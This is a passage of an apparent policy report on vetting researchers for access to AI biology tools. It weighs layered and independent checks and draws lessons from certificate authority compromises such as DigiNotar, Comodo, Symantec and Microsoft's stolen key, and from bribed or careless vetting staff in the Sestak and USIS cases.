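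This doesn't show how often the shared sources fail, but it weakens the argument that five providers would check an impostor in five independent ways. Even an accurate sanctions list is useless against someone whom no government suspects. A registry would make the shared dependence visible, so someone could at least inspect it. Providers that vet separately may not know that they rely on the same supplier until it fails.

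Keeping reviewers apart can make some problems harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams independent would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Providers that never shared information would likewise miss someone who told each of them a different story.

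### Choosing a check with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to checks of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if teams deliberately use different methods. An applicant then has one difficulty for check A and another for check B:

joint failure rate = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

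The covariance is positive if the applicants who get past A also tend to get past B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the applicants who tend to get past A tend to be caught by B. The two checks then fail together less often than if they were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

Nobody should count on two checks doing better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, but they call that case rather contrived and currently see no way to justify assuming one in a real system. A smaller benefit is much easier to get, because any real difference between two checks should reduce their overlap, provided the second check is not too much worse than the first.

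Monitoring what approved researchers do is the obvious candidate for an independent check. Suppose it misses 20 percent of impostors, however good they are at forging documents. Alone, it misses ten times as many as a document check that misses 2 percent. But if the provider adds it to a shared document check, only 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of impostors get past both, the same as if the provider checked the documents a second time. If monitoring missed 10 percent, half as many would get through as with the second document check. Rechecking the documents looks effective mainly because it rejects many clumsy impostors whom the first reviewer has already rejected.

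The assumption that forging skill and careful conduct are unrelated may be too optimistic, since an impostor backed by an intelligence service could be good at both. If monitoring missed 60 percent of the skilled impostors, 1.2 percent of all malicious applicants would get past both checks, and a second look at the documents would have worked better. Monitoring also begins only after the provider has granted access. Even if it detects a suspicious pattern in a week of questions, the impostor will already have the answers to the first few.

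Impostors also adapt, unlike programming errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that the same mathematics still applies, because the defender doesn't know who will attack next or how. Adaptation affects how much work a second success takes. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, each server adds work, but if all the servers run software with the same hidden defect, the extra servers add almost none. Similarly, a company that insists on speaking to his laboratory's safety officer makes more work for an impostor than one that asks for the same letter he has already used.

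Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between keeping safeguards separate and choosing each one to be strong against threats the others tend to miss. Their main example is network intrusion detection software. They recommend measuring how well each detector works against each type of attack, because two detectors with excellent averages may miss the same attacks. Vetting bodies could likewise test each check and record separately how often it approves a person with forged papers, a person using somebody else's identity, and a genuine scientist with a harmful purpose. If the registry is good at catching the first two but poor at catching the third, providers should focus on checking the project and the person's conduct, because another passport inspection would do little to stop a genuine scientist.

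### When reviewers rely on each other

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding a second check can make the first one worse. Adding guards may leave a site less secure if each guard relaxes because he expects the others to notice an intruder. Managers who feel better protected may also take more risks.

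Hospitals provide some evidence about the first of these effects. Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observed nurses giving medicines at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those were checked fully independently. In most of the other cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required double-checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional check, though this may be partly because careful nurses choose to check.

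The study suggests that an organization can require a second check and get something much weaker, though it does not show that the nurses were lazy. A provider's reviewer who sees a valid credential before reading the application is in a similar position to the second nurse, although judging a stranger's research is a different task from giving a child the right dose.

Even moderate carelessness could cancel the benefit of layered vetting. If the providers' reviewers trust the credential too much and stop only half of the impostors who hold one, the failure rate rises from 1.34 percent to the 1.94 percent already calculated for weak extra checks. If the registry's reviewers also relax because they know the providers will look again, and they let through 40 percent of skilled impostors, 3.9 percent of malicious applicants get in somewhere. A single careful check at the registry would let in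 only 2 percent.

One remedy is to ask the second reviewer a different question and hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided. For example, a synthesis company could assess Quispe's reasons for ordering hantavirus fragments before its software shows whether the registry has approved her.

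## What compromised certificate authorities show about corrupted issuers

A second reviewer can stop an impostor who applies for a credential, but not someone who controls the issuer's signing key and can forge one without applying. No registry for AI access is operating yet, so there is no record of forged researcher credentials. But the web has used a similar system, certificate authorities, since the 1990s, and intruders have broken into it several times.

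When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must confirm that it has reached the bank. A certificate authority is a company that checks who controls a website, then signs a certificate linking the site's name to a public key. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and a browser accepts a certificate signed by any authority on its list.

A bank needs a certificate from only one certificate authority, but any other trusted authority can also sign one in the bank's name, even if the bank has never heard of it. Every website therefore depends partly on the worst-run trusted authority. A shared researcher credential would have the same problem.

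### DigiNotar's forged certificates

In 2011, the major browsers trusted DigiNotar, a small company that had begun as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for legally binding electronic signatures. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of DigiNotar's collapse. It is the final report of Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar hired and that later worked for the Dutch interior ministry.

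DigiNotar's staff entered the signing room through a series of electronic doors, the last of which required a hand scan and a PIN code, and two people had to approve each certificate request. The intruder came in over the network, reaching the public web servers on June 17 and the protected network that held the signing servers on July 1. The intruder created the first forged certificate on July 10.

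The two-person rule made no difference because it governed the office procedure and the signing software did not enforce it. Once an employee had activated a signing key with a smartcard, the software automatically signed requests that reached it. DigiNotar kept no record of when employees had used most of the cards, but log entries indicated that some keys had been active during the break-in. The keys were in a separate protected device, but the intruder could use an active key without stealing it by controlling a computer that had access to it.

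DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it ran again on July 19, it revealed the forgeries. The company revoked the ones it could find, discovered more over the next eight days, and hired outside investigators. By the end of July, its employees thought they had contained the problem. DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the government, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

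The company had missed a certificate for Google's websites. From August 4, someone used it on a large scale to intercept connections to Google, almost entirely in Iran. The certificate made a fake Google site look genuine to most browsers, so the attacker could probably read people's email and capture their passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses with intercepted connections. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share one address.

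An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack on August 28 by asking on a Google forum why his browser was showing a warning. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the forged certificate had failed it. DigiNotar withdrew the certificate the next day, 41 days after it first found forgeries. If it had warned browser makers in July, they could have stopped trusting the company before the large-scale interception began.

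Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates and did not claim to have found them all. The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's signing servers, which also generally held the logs, and had tampered with the evidence. Users' browsers had also sent the company status requests for eight serial numbers that matched no certificate the investigators could find. Because nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, the affected authorities had to withdraw all of them.

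At the 2 percent error rate assumed earlier, a registry's reviewers would have to assess 26,550 malicious applicants to make 531 mistaken approvals. One attacker has little use for that many credentials at once, but he can keep the extras for when the registry withdraws the ones it knows about, or give them to other people.

### What it cost to drop DigiNotar

On August 31, a Dutch official said the security of DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government services, was not in doubt because the state's certificates were handled separately. By September 2, Fox-IT had found that the intruder had also compromised the server that issued government certificates. A few weeks later, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, quoted the official's statement with some disbelief.

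The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day and took over management of the company. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar dropped it too. But the government kept its own websites online with the doubtful certificates because taking them down would have disrupted too much internet traffic, according to Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites*. The interior minister advised visitors to be careful.

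DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20, but its government certificates remained in use until September 28, and most of its other public certificates lasted until November 1. Even after that, the Dutch tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates with additional security measures.

The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the state later claimed €8.7 million from the bankrupt company for new certificates and other expenses, up from an earlier claim of €1 million. The bankruptcy trustee said there was no money to pay it. The claim doesn't include the losses of DigiNotar's private customers or the harm to the people in Iran.

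The trustee also challenged the telecoms regulator in court, arguing that it had acted too drastically in response to Fox-IT's report and paid too little attention to DigiNotar and its customers. Anyone who can withdraw trust from a vetting registry can expect the same complaint, and will probably have to decide whether to do so before investigators finish.

### How Comodo survived

Four months before the first DigiNotar forgery, an attacker took over the account of a reseller for Comodo, a larger issuer. Comodo let some resellers check customers and submit orders, and the attacker used the account to order nine false certificates for seven names, including Google, Yahoo and Skype. According to Comodo's incident report (2011), he definitely received one and may have received the rest.

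*Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), by Firefox maker Mozilla, reports that an internal check caught the orders almost immediately. Comodo withdrew all nine certificates and alerted browser makers and the owners of the real websites. By the time the attacker tested the one certificate he was known to have, Comodo's server was already reporting it as withdrawn. Controls that Comodo had added stopped another attempt through a reseller's account 11 days later.

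The Comodo attacker didn't compromise the company's signing keys or its own systems. He could order certificates but couldn't alter the records of his orders, so Comodo could identify all nine certificates and revoke only those. DigiNotar's intruder controlled both the signing and much of the evidence of what had been signed. A vetting registry should therefore recover much more easily from the theft of a reviewer's account than from a break-in on its signing server, provided the reviewer's account can't change old records.

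Containment also depended on browser makers, who had to send out updates that blocked the nine certificates, as BTW Media's *Sectigo’s Comodo inheritance shows how certificate trust can fail through delegated issuance* recounts. Browsers at the time often accepted a certificate if they could not reach the issuer to check whether it was still valid, and someone who could intercept a user's connection could usually block that check too.

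Comodo had also trusted some resellers too much. Silicon UK reported that about 9 percent of Comodo's partners, including the compromised reseller, could use their own procedure to confirm that a customer controlled a website. A registry that lets universities vouch for their own staff would delegate its checks in much the same way.

Some critics wanted browsers to stop trusting Comodo altogether. Browsers trust a small number of root certificates directly, and issuers normally use these to create intermediate certificates, which sign website certificates. A browser maker can then block one intermediate without affecting the others. Comodo had signed the nine forgeries directly from a root, so blocking everything signed that way would also have blocked legitimate websites that depended on that root.

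Comodo's certificate business still exists under the name Sectigo. Its quick response helps explain why, but browser makers would also have found Comodo much harder to drop than the smaller DigiNotar. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much Comodo's size helped.

### Removing Symantec over 21 months

Symantec shows the problem of size more clearly. It owned several well-known certificate brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla discussion list drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organizations.

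Google's investigators concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017). Symantec strongly objected to Google's response. A wrongly issued certificate breaks the industry's rules but isn't necessarily a forgery, so the figure can't be compared directly with DigiNotar's 531.

Whatever the right number was, the Chrome team had lost confidence in Symantec. It still couldn't stop accepting the company's certificates overnight without breaking a large number of honest websites. Google therefore set out a schedule:

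| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | DigiCert, a competitor that was buying the business, took over issuing certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome stopped accepting almost all the others from Symantec's old systems |

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that Chrome stopped trusting the oldest certificates first because they were the most at risk. The process ended 21 months after the discussion-list post. For most of that time, users depended on certificates from an issuer that Chrome's developers no longer trusted.

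The delay was probably sensible, since website owners needed time to get replacement certificates, even though any of them could buy one from another company. Even with the delay, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites would stop working if their owners had not acted. Businesses could exempt their own computers until January 2019.

Replacing certificates is normally slow, even when nobody suspects an attack. In 2019, the Dutch government found that some of its certificates had incorrect numbers, which did not make them unsafe. Computable reported that the government planned to replace them over 14 months to avoid outages.

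Browser makers have since found a gentler way to remove an issuer. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established American issuer, after what it described as years of compliance failures. This took effect that November, and certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025. That summer, Chrome cut off new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary in the same way, with about two months' notice.

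A registry's providers could do the same to a vetting body that had become careless. They would refuse its new credentials and let existing ones expire, so that Quispe could finish her hantavirus project while she applied elsewhere. But this works only if the old credentials are sound and nobody can backdate a new one. Chrome relies on timestamps from public certificate logs to tell when a certificate was issued. An intruder with a registry's signing key could put any date on a forgery, so providers could not safely accept older credentials unless someone else had recorded when each one was issued.

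### One Microsoft key and 22 organizations

A single central issuer is more like Microsoft's system for signing in to email than like the certificate business, which has many competing companies. After a user signs in, Microsoft creates a token, a small signed file that identifies the user to its mail servers. In 2023, hackers forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had made in 2016.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that hackers had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The board described the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as a group affiliated with the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

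The group picked its targets, so the count of 22 understates the danger. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant the key could have opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, the company's email service for organizations.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business signing keys in one list, but had not properly updated the software that it and its partners used to tell them apart. A registry could easily make the same mistake. It might sign low-risk credentials with one key and the highest-level credentials with a better-protected key, then give every provider the same program for checking them. If that program didn't check that each credential was signed with the right key for its level, a thief who stole the low-level key could create top-level credentials that every provider would accept.

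The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, and after one replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. A registry's managers would also be tempted to stop replacing keys, because a failed change could lock out thousands of researchers, while an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it.

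The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the theft through an alert it had written for unusual access to its mail. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the department's staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. After that, only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

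Microsoft saw the hackers return to sending deceptive emails almost immediately after it invalidated the key. A central issuer can therefore act very quickly once it knows which key is compromised, without going out of business. But Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for how the hackers got the key, and in March 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft still had no answer and that the hackers might have obtained other keys too. A registry in that position would have to ask providers to trust its new key though it could not explain how it lost the old one.

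Microsoft was also slow to admit this. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realized it had no evidence for part of it. It corrected the statement six months later, after repeated questions from the board.

The case somewhat supports the claim that a shared registry would attract stronger attackers. Security companies link the same group to a 2011 theft from RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. At least one well-resourced group seems to look for issuers whose secrets give access to many other systems. But a foreign government has an obvious reason to want diplomats' email, and it may value access to biology tools much less.

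### Where researcher credentials differ

The web had many certificate issuers when DigiNotar was compromised, and that one small company was enough to endanger users everywhere, so the case is not a clear argument against centralization. The Microsoft case involved a single issuer and a single key. In both cases, everyone relying on the issuer accepted its signature without any further check.

The number of credentials matters more than the number of issuers. Hundreds of millions of web certificates are in use, and software issues most of them automatically. A registry for AI access might start at about the size of the Federal Select Agent Program. If 9,000 researchers joined over a year, a provider that saw every new credential would receive about 36 each working day. One or two employees could contact each institution and ask whether the person worked there. These employees would have to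 work for the provider, not the registry, because a forger bypasses the registry's reviewers, as DigiNotar's intruder bypassed the two-person rule.

Forged researcher credentials would be harder to notice for other reasons too. Chrome could recognize a false Google certificate because Google knows which certificates it uses. If a forger invents a Peruvian virologist, there is no real person to complain. If he uses Quispe's name, she may never learn of the account unless providers notify her or her institute whenever someone first uses a credential in her name. SecureDNA sends similar notices about exempted DNA orders to the laboratory and its biosafety officer.

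The largest difference is that website owners can change issuers. A bank that lost its Symantec certificate could prove that it controlled its website and get another from a competitor, often within minutes. A researcher whose only registry collapsed would have no competitor to turn to, and proving that her work is legitimate takes much longer.

Suppose providers stopped trusting a registry of 9,000 researchers, and a new body had to vet them all again. At two hours each, 20 reviewers working seven hours a day would need about 129 working days, or about six months. Few providers would lock out every vetted scientist for that long, particularly during an epidemic. They would be more likely to keep accepting doubtful credentials, as the Dutch government did with its certificates. The registry's managers would know this, so the threat of removal would give them little reason to be careful.

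### Preparing to replace an issuer

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government advised organizations to use certificates from several suppliers, or to keep a reserve certificate from another supplier for critical work. For researchers, this would mean having at least two vetting bodies that every provider would accept, so that one could take over if the other failed.

A second issuer would limit the disruption but give attackers another key to steal. If each of two issuers had a 1 percent chance a year of losing control of its key, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1.99 percent, almost twice the risk with one. Providers could reduce the danger by limiting whom each issuer can vouch for and by leaving the reserve issuer's key unused until they needed it.

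Removing a bad issuer is also easier if someone else can run it for a while. The Dutch state put its own director in charge of DigiNotar, and DigiCert took over from Symantec. The providers that set up a registry could name a successor in the founding contract and give it a current copy of the vetting files. The successor could then issue new credentials from those files in a day or two, rather than spend six months vetting everybody again.

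That would work only if the files were reliable. At DigiNotar, anyone who controlled the signing servers could change much of the record of what those servers had signed. A registry should therefore keep its vetting files and logs on a separate system that the signing computer can't alter. Staff would then have to move approvals between the systems and investigate any that didn't match, which seems manageable with 9,000 researchers.

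The same records could expose a forgery sooner. DigiNotar's server at first returned "good" when a browser checked a serial number the company had never issued, because the technical standard required the server to report only certificates the company had withdrawn. On September 1, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar switched to a list of certificates it knew to be valid and treated everything else as withdrawn.

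Chew's prototype credential also relies on a list of withdrawn credentials, which would not include a forgery that nobody had discovered. A registry could instead send each provider a list of every genuine credential it had issued. A list of 32-byte digital fingerprints for 9,000 credentials would take up about 288 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Each fingerprint would have to cover the entire credential because a forgery could reuse a genuine serial number, as Hoogstraaten and colleagues warned DigiNotar's intruder might have done. The list would not help if the intruder could edit it, which is another reason to produce it on a separate system.

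Providers would also need to hear about a break-in quickly, and could hold a registry to the 24-hour deadline that OpenAI sets for its biology customers. DigiNotar's managers had a strong incentive to keep quiet because disclosure was likely to destroy the company. A registry whose only product is trust would have the same incentive. A contract could weaken it by promising that providers would first suspend the compromised key and move researchers to the successor, and would drop the registry permanently only if it had hidden the break-in or failed to fix its cause.

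These arrangements would be unreliable if the registry first tried them during an emergency. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because a replacement had once gone badly wrong. A registry could replace its signing key every three months and reissue every credential from the separate files each time, starting with a small group of researchers so that a mistake would not lock everyone out. If these replacements did not interrupt Quispe's work, providers would have much less reason to hesitate when a key was stolen.

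## Bribed, coerced and careless vetting staff

A registry's own reviewer can approve the wrong person without breaking in, as an intruder would have to do to forge a credential. The reviewer might do it for money, under a threat, or because there are too many files to read properly. In each case, the registry would hold an approval that matches the credential and carries a real employee's name, so comparing the records, which exposed DigiNotar's forgeries, would not reveal the problem.

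The evidence of an improper approval depends on why the reviewer gave it. A bribe leaves payments and people who know about them, and a reviewer who sells many approvals may also have an unusually low refusal rate. Someone who threatens a reviewer may want only one approval, so there may be no payment and no pattern, and the reviewer, who is best placed to report the threat, is afraid to. Signs of a hurried reviewer include approvals that come too fast and files that nobody opened.

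Hurried reviewers also don't choose which impostors they let through. Suppose an investigator passes 4 percent of impostors and a second reader catches half of those, which gives the 2 percent error rate assumed earlier. If 40 percent of files skip the second reading, the rate rises to 2.8 percent. By contrast, an impostor who has bribed the person deciding his case has a close to 100 percent chance of getting through.

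### Michael Sestak's 500 visas

From August 2010 to September 2012, Michael Sestak ran the section of the US consulate in Ho Chi Minh City that handles visas for temporary visitors. He reviewed applications, interviewed applicants and issued visas. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Consulate Official Sentenced to 64 Months in Prison*, he and a friend, Binh Vo, arranged to sell visas. Recruiters found customers, many of whom the United States had already refused, and Sestak learned their names before their interviews. He then tried to approve them all, often regardless of whether their applications were true.

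Sestak and his partners submitted about 500 fraudulent applications, and the consulate approved the overwhelming majority. Customers paid between $15,000 and $70,000. The scheme brought in at least $9.78 million, of which Sestak received over $3 million, or roughly $6,000 per application. He moved the money through China and bought nine properties in Thailand. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to cooperate. He later received a sentence of 64 months in prison, and Vo received eight years.

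The group advertised a money-back guarantee, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Foreign Service Officer Charged With Conspiracy To Defraud The United States*. The advertising brought in customers, but it also let hundreds of people know that visas were for sale. In July 2012 an informant told consular officials that 50 to 70 people from one village had paid for visas, according to West Hawaii Today's *Foreign Service officer made millions in visa-for-money scam, feds charge* (2013). Investigators then traced the online applications and the money, and connected fraudulent visas to an internet address that Vo's sister controlled.

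The government had also vetted Sestak himself, since he held what the Justice Department calls a sensitive position. In September 2012, as he was leaving the consulate, he filled in a questionnaire to extend his Navy security clearance. He answered "no" to questions about foreign bank accounts and property, although he already had a Thai account and had agreed to buy four properties in Phuket, Tuoi Tre News reported. A month later, agents asked him whether any Americans at the consulate had unexpectedly come into money, and he said he couldn't think of anybody. A registry that relied on its reviewers to declare their own conflicts of interest would have the same weakness.

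### A refusal rate of 8 percent

Sestak's decisions looked odd even without the informant. West Hawaii Today reported that the consulate refused 35.1 percent of 31,386 applications between May 1 and September 6, 2012, while Sestak refused only 8.2 percent of the 5,489 he handled. That means his colleagues refused about 41 percent of the rest. His rate fell to 3.8 percent in August, shortly before he left.

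This is a large gap, but bribery explains only part of it. Even if he sold all 500 visas in those four months and would otherwise have refused every buyer, his refusal rate without the bribes would have been about 17 percent, still less than half that of his colleagues. He may also have been lenient or had easier cases. A supervisor who saw the figures would have had good reason to review some of his files, but could not have concluded from the rate alone that he was taking bribes.

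Wrongful approvals may go unnoticed. In an article republished by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, the former Foreign Service officer David Seminara recalled that friends, relatives and senators bombarded consulates with questions about visa refusals, but in all his years in the job nobody had asked him, "why did you issue this person a visa?" A vetting registry would get the same one-sided scrutiny. A legitimate researcher would complain if a reviewer turned her down, and her institute might too, but an impostor has no reason to question his own approval.

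### Selling a reference

A corrupt outsider can also sell the evidence that honest reviewers rely on. Pittmann, a US Navy Reserve officer, took bribes to vouch for Afghans applying to a special visa program that protects people who helped the United States. According to the Justice Department, he said that the applicants' lives were in danger and that he did not think they threatened US national security. He allegedly received thousands of dollars, far less than Sestak did.

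The reviewers who handled those applications may have done nothing wrong. Checking each reviewer's refusal rate would not reveal a scheme like this, because the applications are linked by the name on the letters. A registry could search for people who vouch for unusually many applicants, or for applicants they have no obvious reason to know. Pittmann's case, like Sestak's, began with a tip.

The case is directly relevant to designs where employers vouch for their staff. Feldman and colleagues would have thousands of institutions vouch for researchers, and many of the people signing would have no security training and no one checking their signatures. Each signer could vouch for fewer people than a registry's reviewer could approve, but there would be far more signers whom someone could try to bribe or coerce.

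### 665,000 unfinished background investigations

USIS, a private company, investigated people for US government jobs and security clearances on behalf of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversaw about 90 percent of clearance investigations. USIS's contract required a reviewer to read every investigator's report before the company sent a case to OPM. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that from March 2008 to September 2012 USIS sent OPM at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 percent of its cases, with one or more reports unreviewed.

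The alleged motive was revenue. OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 per investigation, most of it as soon as USIS marked the fieldwork finished. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". They used software to mark batches of reports as reviewed, starting with the simplest, and did more of it at the end of each month, quarter and year, when managers needed to meet financial targets. The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) found that at least 75 percent of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue.

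OPM analysed one week of data from February 2011 and found that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports, an average of 3,278 each. In a 40-hour week, that is one report every 44 seconds per employee. Computer records also showed that USIS had marked many reports as reviewed when none of its reviewers had opened them.

USIS blamed software problems. The alleged dumping continued for another 17 months, and OPM gave the company a $4.3 million performance award for that fiscal year. In December 2011 a new five-year fieldwork contract worth $2.46 billion took effect. OPM may have believed the explanation, but it also relied on USIS for much of its work, and dropping the company would have created an enormous backlog.

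USIS allegedly held back its dumping while OPM's auditors were on site in September 2011, then caught up in October. It also had a second OPM contract to do final checks on finished cases, including some of its own. Employees allegedly used what they learned from that work to guess which cases federal staff would examine, and avoided dumping those. An OPM official told the House committee that he had no proof of such collusion, though the Justice Department alleged it soon afterwards. In February 2014 OPM restricted the final checks to federal employees.

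Blake Percival, who managed 350 USIS employees, filed the lawsuit in July 2011. He said the company had fired him the month before for refusing to dump cases. USIS and its parent company eventually settled by giving up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. The Justice Department noted that the lawsuit's claims were only allegations and that the settlement did not determine liability.

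Nobody knows how many unsuitable people got clearances as a result. A case that missed its review could still have been investigated, although Percival alleged that some investigations were missing too. OPM's staff reviewed all six of the cases the complaint gives as examples. USIS had also investigated Aaron Alexis, who killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, but the House Democratic staff did not show that it had dumped his file. One obstacle in his case was that the Seattle police, who had a reputation for ignoring background investigators, did not cooperate.

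Vetting can also be careless without a profit motive. In 1999, when the Defense Department oversaw clearance investigations before OPM took them over, congressional auditors examined 530 of them and found that the vast majority fell short of federal standards. Half had taken 204 days or more. Congress responded to the delays with tighter deadlines in 2004. USIS later reported that it had cut its number of 180-day-old cases from 21,000 to 50 in a single quarter, which should have raised suspicion.

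A registry that earned a fee for each decision or had a strict deadline would have similar incentives, though these might not always favour impostors. A hurried reviewer would approve a professor at a famous university in minutes, but checking Quispe's institute would mean calling Arequipa, and refusing her would be quicker.

### Threats and pressure

Coercion is the hardest of the three to document. A reviewer who gives in to a threat has probably broken the law and may be protecting her family or a secret, so she has strong reasons to keep quiet. If her employer finds out, it may prefer a quiet resignation to a trial. Few cases are therefore likely to become public, even if threats are fairly common. Neither Sestak nor USIS is an example of coercion.

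Sestak's case shows how a bribed official could later be coerced. His partners knew about the bribes, and anyone who knew about the Thai property could have reported him for lying on his clearance form. There is no sign that they threatened him, but a reviewer who has sold one approval would find it hard to refuse the same buyer a second.

Ordinary pressure from colleagues is better documented. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, State Department inspectors examined whether consular officers were under undue pressure to issue visas to applicants the officers had concerns about. Other embassy staff can recommend an applicant through a referral system. A referral sometimes lets the applicant skip part of the process and creates at least an impression of special treatment. The inspectors found that the department had significantly strengthened its safeguards.

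A reviewer at a registry might get a similar call from a health ministry, or from a provider that wants a large customer approved by Friday. Recording every such request would be an easy precaution, but it would do little against a threat to a reviewer's children. A reviewer threatened this way needs someone she can tell without losing her job, and a way to suspend the credential without alerting the person who demanded it.

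### How much goes undetected

State Department investigators substantiated 28 cases of visa malfeasance by US employees between 2001 and 2004. We can't calculate a detection rate from that figure, because nobody knows how many other employees sold visas in those years. The count also depends on how hard the government looked. According to *Border Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, investigators could not get warrants to search the homes or offices of US employees stationed abroad. Justice Department officials also thought that the office in charge of visas was somewhat reluctant to investigate. An anonymous blogger on consular affairs writes that before the late 1990s the department sent suspects home or let them retire, which would have left no court record.

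GAO also found that consular posts were not fully carrying out their existing controls. At 6 of the 11 posts it visited, supervisors were not doing all the required oversight, which included reviewing visa decisions. The State Department had no software for spotting abnormal patterns in the visas it issued. It made posts certify their controls once a year, but its Office of Inspector General (OIG) called this a snapshot that did not require meaningful continuous monitoring.

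Known cases are also a biased sample. In all three cases above, somebody reported the scheme: an informant in Vietnam, a tipster in Pittmann's case and a manager at USIS. If each buyer had a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities, a scheme with 500 buyers would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, compared with 1 percent for a scheme with one buyer. Small schemes could therefore be much more common than the court record suggests. They are also the greater danger to a biology registry, which would have few buyers, any one of whom could do great harm.

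### Auditing one registry or many providers

Random audits have the same weakness. The table shows the chance that an audit of a random share of approvals will include at least one that a reviewer sold.

| Approvals sold | 1% re-examined | 10% re-examined | 50% re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 500 | 99% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

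The consulate in Ho Chi Minh City issued 38,071 temporary visas in fiscal year 2012, according to the State Department's *Nonimmigrant Visas Issued by Issuing Office*, so Sestak sold roughly 1.3 percent of them. An auditor who pulled 381 files at random would have expected about five to be his. The auditor might not have recognized them, although an auditor can check a form for false statements.

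To catch a single sold approval reliably, an auditor has to re-examine nearly every approval. A registry that approved 9,000 people a year could do this with three auditors if each file took half an hour. A small provider with 50 files would need only 25 hours of auditing, but it would have difficulty finding someone qualified who does not work for or alongside the reviewer. Small providers could avoid this problem by auditing one another.

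Testing a vetting body with invented applicants would help to measure its competence and would catch careless reviewers, but it would not catch corrupt ones. A bribed reviewer can correctly refuse every invented applicant and still approve the people who paid him.

Rotating staff limits how long a scheme can run, even if nobody detects it. Sestak was due to leave in September 2012, and one of his partners warned in a July email that the opportunity would "only last for a few more months". However, he approved applicants at his highest known rate just before he left. Rotation also has a drawback in biology, where reviewers may need years to learn which projects make sense.

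Random assignment is a cheaper safeguard. Sestak handled about 17 percent of the consulate's applications in his last four months. If a computer had assigned applicants to officers at random, and nobody, including the head of the section, could override it, most of his customers would have seen another officer, and refunds under the money-back guarantee would have ruined the business.

Size helps a registry most against bribed, coerced and careless staff. Suppose 20 reviewers work either at one registry or in groups of four at five providers, and one of the 20 takes bribes. If applications are assigned at random, an impostor who has paid him has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching him at the registry and a 1 in 4 chance at the provider where he works. But the registry's approval gives access to all five providers, while a provider's approval gives access only to that provider, so the impostor gets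 into an average of 0.25 providers either way. A university group with a single reviewer can't use random assignment. Requiring a second approver for the most dangerous tools would further reduce the impostor's chance of getting through the registry.

A central staff is also easier to identify, and a patient adversary could study 20 people whose names appear on a registry's website. The registry could keep reviewers' names private and have applicants deal only with the office. Providers could do that too, but an applicant to a small university group will usually know who reads the applications.

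Audits help only if someone acts on what the auditors find. OPM had the evidence against USIS in April 2011 and kept paying the company. A registry that vetted for every provider might be just as hard to stop, so its auditors would need the power to suspend one reviewer's approvals without closing the registry. The auditors should work for the providers, arrive unannounced, and have no other contract with the registry.

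## What a stolen registry gives an adversary

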